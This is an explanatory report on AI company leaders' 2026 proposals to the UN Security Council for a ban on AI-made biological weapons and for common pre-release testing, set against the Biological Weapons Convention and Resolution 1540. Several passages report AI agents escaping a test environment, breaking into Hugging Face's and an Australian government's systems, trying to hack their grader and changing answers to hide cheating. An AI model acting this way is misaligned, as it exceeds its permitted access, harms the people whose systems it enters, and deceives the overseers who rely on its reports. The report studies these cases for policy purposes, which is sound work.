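# AI companies' proposals for international rules on biological weapons and on testing models before release

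## Biological weapons, AI models and the kinds of international rule

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to support an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common global standards for testing AI models for the risks of misuse and loss of human control, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports. Other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, have backed related measures, some addressed to the world and some only to the US government.

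The Security Council is the UN's fifteen-member body for international peace and security. The proposed tests target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### What it takes to make a biological weapon

A biological weapon is a microbe, virus or toxin intended to harm people, animals or plants, together with any means of delivering it. Someone can grow the same dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine or to spread disease, and only the second purpose makes it a weapon. Specialists describe knowledge, tools or materials as "dual use" when they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes, and much of microbiology is dual use.

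A would-be maker has to get through roughly five stages:

1. Knowledge of which agents cause harm and how scientists work with them.
2. Materials, meaning the agent itself, or the means of obtaining it, and the equipment to handle it.
3. Laboratory skill, much of which people learn at the bench and never write down.
4. Production of enough of the agent, in a usable condition.
5. Delivery to the intended victims.

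Failure at any stage can end the attempt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack caused no known casualties. It killed people with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory who already had the training and access. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the usual view among biosecurity researchers that a lack of know-how and practice stops more people than a lack of motive does.

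General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, help most directly with knowledge. They can collect scattered literature, explain it at the right level and answer follow-up questions. They also help with laboratory skill, because a user can describe a failed experiment and get advice that once required an experienced supervisor. They could also help someone plan production or delivery, as they help with planning in general. They don't supply materials, and a person still has to do the physical work.

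The key measure for policy is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available help, such as the internet. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. This claim is about answering questions. Testing whether good answers help a novice get working results requires a different and much more expensive experiment.

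Biological design tools are narrower models trained on protein structures or genetic sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, and Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute in California, generates stretches of DNA. These tools are relevant to choosing and designing the agent. That work belongs to the knowledge stage but goes beyond anything in the existing literature. Users need to know a good deal of biology to pose a sensible problem, and they need a laboratory to test whether the output works.

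In a 2023 paper, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models could increase the number of people able to cause harm, while biological design tools could increase the worst harm an expert could cause. This distinction is less sharp now because general-purpose models can write code and run specialised software for users who could not do so themselves.

The distinction between general-purpose and biological models still matters for anyone drafting a rule. Lawmakers often identify powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The biological model Evo 2 took roughly a fifth of that and is not general-purpose, so a testing rule written the same way would not cover it. Neither kind of model supplies a physical pathogen,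 which is one reason the companies also want synthesis screening, the checking of orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and of the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

### How a model reaches the public

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Testing for dangerous abilities usually begins during training. Specialists question the model about hazardous subjects and compare its answers with those of human experts. In a more demanding test, researchers give volunteers a harmless laboratory task and see whether those who use the model do better than those who have only the internet. Several developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must apply stronger safeguards or withhold release.

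Developers combine several safeguards. Models are trained to refuse some requests, a separate program called a classifier reads questions and answers and blocks some of them, and developers check who the customer is. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did for Evo 2 with the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

Companies release models in two main ways. With hosted access, which is often paid, the model stays on the company's computers and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The company can watch for misuse, fix a safeguard, or switch the model off. With an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the model's trained parameters. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can change the model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do.

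Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and its safeguards for weaknesses, before release. Testers need access to the model without its safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got past them, and with its safeguards to learn how hard they are to get past. If testers miss a danger in a hosted model, the developer can still partly correct the mistake after release. This is much harder with an open-weight model, so testing is close to the last chance to act on a danger.

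There is also a case for open weights. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, told the Council in September 2026 that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else. He presented open models as a remedy.

Companies already do much of this testing themselves. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports that Amodei told the Council his company checks each of its models for dangerous abilities in fields including biology and cybersecurity, and publishes its risk reports. The proposals would change who does the testing, whether every developer has to submit to it, and what happens after a bad result. An independent evaluator, who has no financial stake in the developer, has less reason to interpret an ambiguous result in the developer's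 favor.

Testing a model at release also comes too late to catch some dangers. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic reported four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. Those incidents concerned computer security, not biology, but a rule that applies only once a product goes on sale would not have covered them.

### Who a rule binds, and what happens on breach

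Six kinds of instrument recur in the proposals. Most international rules bind governments and apply to an AI company or a person in a laboratory only when a government turns them into domestic law, so it makes sense to start with national law.

National law binds people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and courts enforce it. The US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to "knowingly" assist a foreign state or an organisation in doing so, with penalties up to life imprisonment. The knowledge requirement limits the law's use against AI developers, since a company whose model helps a stranger without the company's knowledge has probably not broken it, however careless the company was. A larger limit is that a US statute does little about a developer or a weapon maker in a country that will not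 cooperate.

A treaty binds the states that join it. One example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons. A party that suspects another of cheating may complain to the Security Council. But the convention has no inspectors of its own, so it offers little verification, meaning ways for parties to check that others comply.

AI makes checking harder still. At the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material and chemical and biological agents, can move around the world and leave very little trace. He added that powerful models were already in public hands and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. A treaty between governments is an awkward fit for that situation, though governments still control what companies on their territory may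 do.

A binding Security Council resolution binds every UN member, even those that have not signed it. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to deny support to non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such efforts. A Council committee monitors how states carry it out. The resolution sets no automatic penalty, so a state that does nothing faces consequences only if the Council decides on them separately.

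The advantage of a Security Council resolution is speed, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto it. The Council also has to accept that the subject concerns peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which convened the September 2026 meeting, based its case on the argument that AI makes it easier to get cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

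Two governments can also issue a joint declaration. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a declaration is a political commitment that no court can enforce, though a government that breaks it loses trust. It is weak law, but rivals can agree on it quickly when neither wants the outcome it is meant to prevent. The Center on International Cooperation describes a newer US–China arrangement of September 2026, on AI incidents, as similarly narrow. For Amodei's first request, a narrow agreement means an international agreement confined to one prohibited use that rival states can all oppose. It could be a treaty, a resolution or a declaration, and its force would depend heavily on which form it took.

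Technical standards are not legally binding by themselves. Expert committees write them, and firms adopt them to satisfy customers or because a law or contract refers to them. ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, sets requirements for producing synthetic genes, including security screening. A firm that ignores it may lose a certificate or a buyer. Amodei's second request, common standards for tests, is closest to this category. A common test would have legal force only where a government required developers to take it.

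Voluntary commitments are promises that apply only to the companies that make them. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic welcomed commitments from over 16 frontier AI companies to follow safety and security plans, and described its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as the first of its kind. A company that doesn't follow its plan risks its reputation, and possibly a lawsuit if it misled customers or investors, but it can also change the plan.

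### The companies' calls since 2023

The companies' appeals to the Council began on 18 July 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed its first formal meeting on AI, convened by the United Kingdom. Clark mainly argued that the world could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies, including his own. He said that because companies had the computers, data and capital, they would keep deciding how the technology developed unless governments built their own expertise.

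He thought the danger came from misuse and unpredictability, and that the small number of developers made both worse. As an example of misuse, he said that a system that helps people understand biology may also help someone create a biological weapon. He illustrated unpredictability by comparing AI development to building engines without understanding combustion. Users find purposes that the developers never foresaw, and faults may not appear until after release.

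Clark proposed measurement as the remedy. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without them, he argued, governments could not hold developers to account, and companies kept an information advantage over the officials meant to oversee them. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, his own published version of the speech, Clark (2023) says it would make sense for governments to invest in better ways of testing. He believed that any regulation that began with "grand policy ideas" and no means of measurement would fail.

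Clark's request was modest, since he did not ask for a ban, a treaty or a new institution. Guterres went further at the same meeting and welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A sceptic could read Clark's speech as self-interested, because a company has reasons to prefer tests to prohibitions, but he also warned the Council about regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer their own regulator. In his published introduction, he wrote that solving safety might not mean much if power over AI stayed concentrated. His description of the gap is partly out of date, because several governments have since set up bodies that test advanced models. There was still no common international standard when Amodei asked for one three years later.

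The Council held its second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, at the initiative of the United States, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records. The companies' own calls run as follows:

- 18 July 2023: Clark's briefing to the Security Council.
- February 2025: Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit, addressed to governments generally.
- June 2026: the joint call for legislation on AI and biological weapons by Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.
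- June 2026: Amodei's essay on mandatory testing, addressed to the US government and the subject of the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei's call to pace the development of AI, addressed to the industry and to governments.
- 23 September 2026: the briefings by Amodei and Altman to the Security Council.

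## What Anthropic and OpenAI asked of the UN Security Council in September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened the meeting of 23 September while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Four people briefed the members before governments spoke. A French official had said the day before that Yoshua Bengio would speak first, followed by Altman, then Amodei and Delangue by remote link (The Brussels Times, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025.

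The Council had already discussed AI at formal meetings in 2023 and 2024. It held an open debate in September 2025, where speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned about its use as a weapon, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. Members also held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026).

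The Council's meeting on 23 September was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the research group Security Council Report. Clark had warned the Council in 2023 about systems prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior" (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). In 2026 the speakers could point to actual cases. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

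A European diplomat told Reuters that this was the Council's business because algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war (Newsit, *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ*, 2026).

### Amodei's requests

Amodei based his argument on the speed of AI progress, telling the Council that four years earlier AI could barely write a line of code and that it now wrote most of the code at Anthropic. If the trend held for another year or two, he expected the equivalent of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Stanciuc reports that he considered both misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and loss of control too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries.

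Press accounts differ on what he asked for. The Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) lists two requests: global rules for testing new models and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds stronger systems of evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. 444 was condensing agency reports, so its shorter list doesn't prove that he left the other items out. Only the full text of the speech could show whether he presented incident reporting as a separate request and whether "verification" meant sending inspectors.

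Amodei asked the Council to start with narrow agreements and gave a ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example. As reported, he didn't say what legal form the ban should take, how anyone would detect a breach, or which agreements should come next.

He also didn't specify, in his reported remarks, whom the ban would bind. If it bound governments, it would forbid one method of doing what the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to do by any method. If it bound individuals, it would cover the bioterrorists he warned about, but an extra offence is unlikely to deter someone willing to release a pathogen. Binding developers would be the biggest change, because companies would have to take steps to keep strangers from using their models for weapons, such as testing the models or blocking certain answers.

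He is very unlikely to have meant a ban on all uses of AI in biology. On the day of the speech, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with features like those of CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists use to edit genes, though Amodei called the finding preliminary. A company with that kind of research to protect will want a ban that depends on the purpose of the work.

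**Common testing standards.** Amodei named two things to test for, misuse and loss of human control. He didn't specify who would write the standard, who would run the tests, or whether a developer could test its own models. He also didn't say what should follow a failed test, although he had answered that question for an American audience in June. He wrote then that the US government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). There is no sign that he asked the Council for a similar power. He may have been realistic, since the United States rejected any global regulatory scheme at the same meeting.

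The two risks also call for different tests. A misuse test measures uplift, while a test for loss of control has to find out what the model does on its own initiative, and the model may behave differently while people are watching. Bengio told the Council that the agents in that summer's incidents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its outside evaluators to be able to spot a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. A common standard that did not check for such pretence would pass models that had only learned to behave well in tests.

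**Evaluation and verification.** Applying a testing standard requires people with the skill, computers and access to run the tests, and they would have to keep rewriting the tests as models improve. On Amodei's account of the past four years, a fixed test would soon be too easy. "Verification" is harder to interpret. It could mean checking that a company has reported its test results honestly, which an evaluator inside the company can do. It could also mean checking that a state keeps an agreement, which normally requires some right to inspect what happens on that state's territory. States are far more reluctant to grant that right, so the difficulty of reaching an agreement depends largely on which meaning he intended.

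If incident reporting was a separate request, it may have been the easiest to grant. As the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. 444 reports that OpenAI told the Australian government only months later, in a message to a general email address. A rule that named a contact point and a deadline would have fixed that without requiring agreement on how to test models. As reported, Amodei specified neither, and he didn't define a "serious" incident or say whether companies would report to their own governments or to an international body.

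### Altman's more general appeal

Altman made fewer concrete requests. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he told the Council, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). He warned that the technology could move faster than institutions could respond, and that too few people could end up with too much power. He called for "extreme care" and said the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seemed too important to delay. He said OpenAI would follow a "middle path" between blind optimism and "doomerism".

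He said more firmly that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should shape them through democratic processes. He added that this would require international cooperation, and that rival countries had come together before when faced with a powerful new technology. His position is hard to turn into a global rule because China has a veto in the Council and no competitive national elections. A rule that depended on democratic accountability would leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

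Newsit reports that an OpenAI official, previewing Altman's remarks on 22 September, told reporters he would ask for common ways to measure what AI systems can do and to judge companies' safeguards. This is the closest thing to a concrete request. If he made it, he and Amodei wanted much the same thing from the Council, though Altman explicitly included safeguards. The preview is evidence of what OpenAI planned, but weaker evidence of what Altman said in the chamber.

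The Iranian news agency Mehr also credits Altman with three principles: people should stay in control of AI, get tangible benefits from it and gain more power to act as individuals. Its report, *ورود هوش مصنوعی به دستور کار شورای امنیت سازمان ملل* (2026), is weak evidence for what he said in New York. Even if the account is right, the principles don't specify what governments should require of developers. Altman did not name any prohibited uses or any consequences for companies that fell short.

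### Bengio and Delangue

Bengio agreed with the companies about the danger and held them responsible for it. He told the ambassadors that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He knew that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that the agents' behaviour that summer was well documented and that independent experts had confirmed it.

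He called for licensing of frontier AI, Stanciuc reports. Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for an authority's approval, whereas under a testing standard it may go ahead unless a law stops it. Amodei's request included no consequence for failing the test, but under licensing a model that failed would get no licence. The main open questions are whether the licence would cover training a model, releasing it or both, and who would issue it. A national government could already license companies in its territory, but no international body has that power over AI companies.

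Bengio also attacked the companies' claim that each must keep racing because the others will. He said the race results from their own choices: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that any single company can hold a model back. It is less clear that doing so would slow the others, and Amodei bases his case for coordination on that doubt.

Amodei (2026) has since conceded part of Bengio's point. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the market and set an example on safety that competitors feel pressure to copy, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the strategy draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence in return for safety practices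 that he considers far too weak. If that's right, Anthropic is helping to create the pressure it cites as a reason for not slowing down alone.

Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, drew a different lesson from the attack. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue concluded that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself".

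Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has an interest in that conclusion, but the incident is evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. It is less relevant to biological weapons, because a company under cyberattack can sometimes repair the weakness within hours, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes months even when the science goes well. An open model that helps attackers and defenders equally may therefore be worth releasing in computer security but not in biology. Anyone drafting a common testing standard would have to decide whether the two fields should have the same rules for release.

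### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had published his broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), eleven days before the meeting. Its main call, which he repeated to the Council, is that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies stop training models.

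Two developments persuaded Amodei of the need for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, he writes, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents went after targets that nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He lists bioterrorism among AI's risks, but neither of these reasons for slowing down depends on it.

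He also believes that an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk, because they go wrong in instructive ways. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

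The plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and called on governments to require it of other companies.
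2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are "legally challenging", Amodei writes, and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

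He names no treaty, institution or test in his summary of the third step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he accepts this step would be considerably harder than the others. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. In his November essay, he described the step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

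These aims are in tension. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead, an argument that works well in Washington but poorly in Beijing. A ban on AI-made biological weapons avoids this problem because neither country would fall behind by accepting it. That may be why he asked the Council to begin with narrow agreements, though this is an inference from the two texts, not a reason he is known to have given.

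### What has become of the evaluator pledge

Altman replied to the essay on X, agreeing that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". He called giving evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

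Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff members of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had begun work inside the company. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic fears that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The six work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

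METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms followed some argument. Reuters reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

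The arrangement is weaker on biological weapons. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Its investigation is narrow and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although the company says it will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review. Some caution is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do in biology might help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic could address that risk by redacting parts of SecureBio's reports, as it can with METR's, without requiring approval.

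Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a regulator chooses the examiners and has legal authority, while Anthropic chose METR. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objected to the team's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and called it a pilot.

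A separate METR project gives some idea of what such access can achieve. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. Its researchers had analysed internal company data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

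Amodei told the Council in September that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. METR's estimate doesn't show that he broke this promise, because the promise was about releases and METR measured progress inside the company. The estimate does show that Anthropic can honor the embedded-evaluator pledge and keep accelerating. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other companies how to go faster.

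In his November essay, Amodei proposed turning the pledge into law. He listed five principles for legislation on frontier AI: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Until a legislature acts on them, Anthropic hosts its evaluators voluntarily.

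## A ban on using AI to make biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention

Amodei gave the Security Council one example of a narrow agreement, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments had already banned such weapons, however they are made, in the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention went further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. It has 189 parties, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

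A new ban is therefore worth the diplomatic effort only if it covers conduct that the Convention doesn't, or makes the existing ban easier to enforce.

### What the Convention already forbids

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The article defines a banned weapon by its intended purpose instead of listing banned agents or methods, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. If a government keeps far more anthrax bacteria than its vaccine work could need, the size of the stock is evidence of a violation.

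For governments, a ban on AI-made biological weapons would mostly repeat Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. The article covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it makes no legal difference whether a scientist took a microbe from the soil, altered it in a laboratory or built it from a sequence that an AI model proposed. The parties confirmed this reading at their 2011 review conference, where they agreed that Article I applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences "and in other fields of science".

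Article I less clearly covers work that stays on a computer. It does not mention research, and AI helps most before anyone has made anything. A ministry that asks a model to design a pathogen for an attack has probably begun to "develop" a weapon, but a design is not yet an agent, and the ministry could call it research. The allowance for "protective" purposes leaves more room for evasion. Defence laboratories may study dangerous agents to prepare vaccines and detectors, and one could use a model to design new threats and claim to be anticipating an enemy. The Convention forbids this if the real purpose is hostile, but an outsider would struggle to prove that purpose. An agreement that limited such design work even for defence would go beyond Article I, but Amodei, as reported, didn't ask for one.

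Under Article III, a party may not transfer a banned agent or weapon to "any recipient whatsoever", and may not "in any way" assist a state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or acquire one. An AI model is not an agent or a weapon, so the clause on assistance matters more here. A government that knowingly gave another government's weapons programme the use of a model would break that clause. Read literally, though, the clause does not cover assistance to private people.

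The Convention covers private people and companies through Article IV, which requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the making of biological weapons within its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A government that knew a company's product was helping weapon makers at home could hardly claim to have met the duty to "prevent" if it did nothing. But the article lets each government choose its measures, and it concerns the place where someone makes the weapon. If a model running in California helps a person make a weapon in another country, that country clearly has a duty to stop the person, but it is debatable whether the United States has a duty to restrain the model.

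Article V of the convention requires the parties to consult one another about problems. Article VI allows them to complain to the Security Council and obliges them to cooperate with any investigation it starts. Russia was the first to use Article VI, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Any permanent member could also veto an investigation into a complaint about AI.

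Article X, by contrast, commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, which poorer countries regard as what they get in return for joining. A rule that kept the best biological AI models from their scientists would revive an old dispute about exports. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes transfer controls as among the most contested subjects in the current talks.

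### What Resolution 1540 adds

The Security Council dealt with private weapon makers in April 2004. It declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened international peace, and this finding allowed it to lay down binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as a legal briefing by Chatham House explains. Three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* contain the main duties:

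- Paragraph 1: states must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire or use these weapons.
- Paragraph 2: states must pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire or use them. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance.
- Paragraph 3: states must set up domestic controls to prevent the weapons from spreading, including appropriate controls over "related materials".

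Article III's clause on assistance covers only help to states and international organisations. Paragraph 1 fills this gap by forbidding governments to support private people and groups. The three paragraphs apply whatever the method, so paragraph 2 covers a bioterrorist who learns from an AI model just as it covers one who learns from a textbook. The definition of a non-state actor, any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, is broad enough to include an AI company.

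The definition of "related materials" decides how far the resolution applies to AI models. The term includes technology that could help someone design or produce a biological weapon, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers that technology or a state has put it on its national control list. A government could therefore bring a biological design tool under paragraph 3's duty to control related materials by listing it, without waiting for a new agreement.

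The resolution is weaker in practice than on paper. It requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures but does not define either term. The Council's monitoring committee has a mandate until 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but it cannot send inspectors.

### One case, three actors

Suppose a frontier model gives a user substantial help towards a biological weapon without the developer's intent or knowledge. The user might be a scientist in a state laboratory or a private person working alone. The table shows how the existing rules apply to the scientist, the private person and the developer, assuming that all three are in a country that belongs to the Convention.

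| Actor | Biological Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 | National criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Article I forbids the work, with or without AI. Nobody has a routine right to inspect. | Mostly irrelevant, since the laboratory acts for a state. Paragraph 1 applies if the state helps a private group. | Usually forbids the work, but the prosecutor serves the government that ordered it. |
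| Private person | No direct duty. Article IV requires the government to prohibit and prevent the work. | Paragraph 2 requires every state to make the work a crime, including an attempt. | A serious crime where the state has passed and enforces such a law. |
| Developer that helped without knowing | No direct duty. Article IV requires prevention but does not specify safeguards for AI models. | Paragraph 2 covers assistance but does not define the knowledge required. Paragraph 3 requires specific controls on the model only if someone has listed it. | Knowing help is a crime. Careless help usually isn't. |

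A state laboratory that uses AI to make biological weapons already breaks a clear rule, and a separate ban on using AI would not make the violation easier to detect. Private individuals are also completely prohibited from making these weapons in principle, although some governments have weak laws or enforce them poorly. A new ban might push those governments to act, but they have had a binding duty to do so since 2004.

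The gap is in the developer's row, since none of the three bodies of law in the table clearly requires an AI company to test what its product does, watch how people use it or block some answers. The US statute of 1989 has a knowledge requirement, as criminal law typically does, because otherwise a bookseller or a chemistry teacher could go to prison for a stranger's crime. Unlike a bookseller, though, an AI company can test, monitor and restrict its product.

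Two regional laws have begun to address this gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make or use biological weapons. Both laws impose regulatory duties but do not change the criminal law on accomplices.

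A ban worded as "No one may use AI to make a biological weapon" would not change AI developers' legal obligations. To do that, it would have to require them to take reasonable steps to prevent such use, which would make it closer to a safety regulation than a weapons ban.

### Why the Convention has no verification

The 1972 Convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union soon violated it. Although it was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official copies, it spent the following years building the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States had no right to inspect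 the site, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council.

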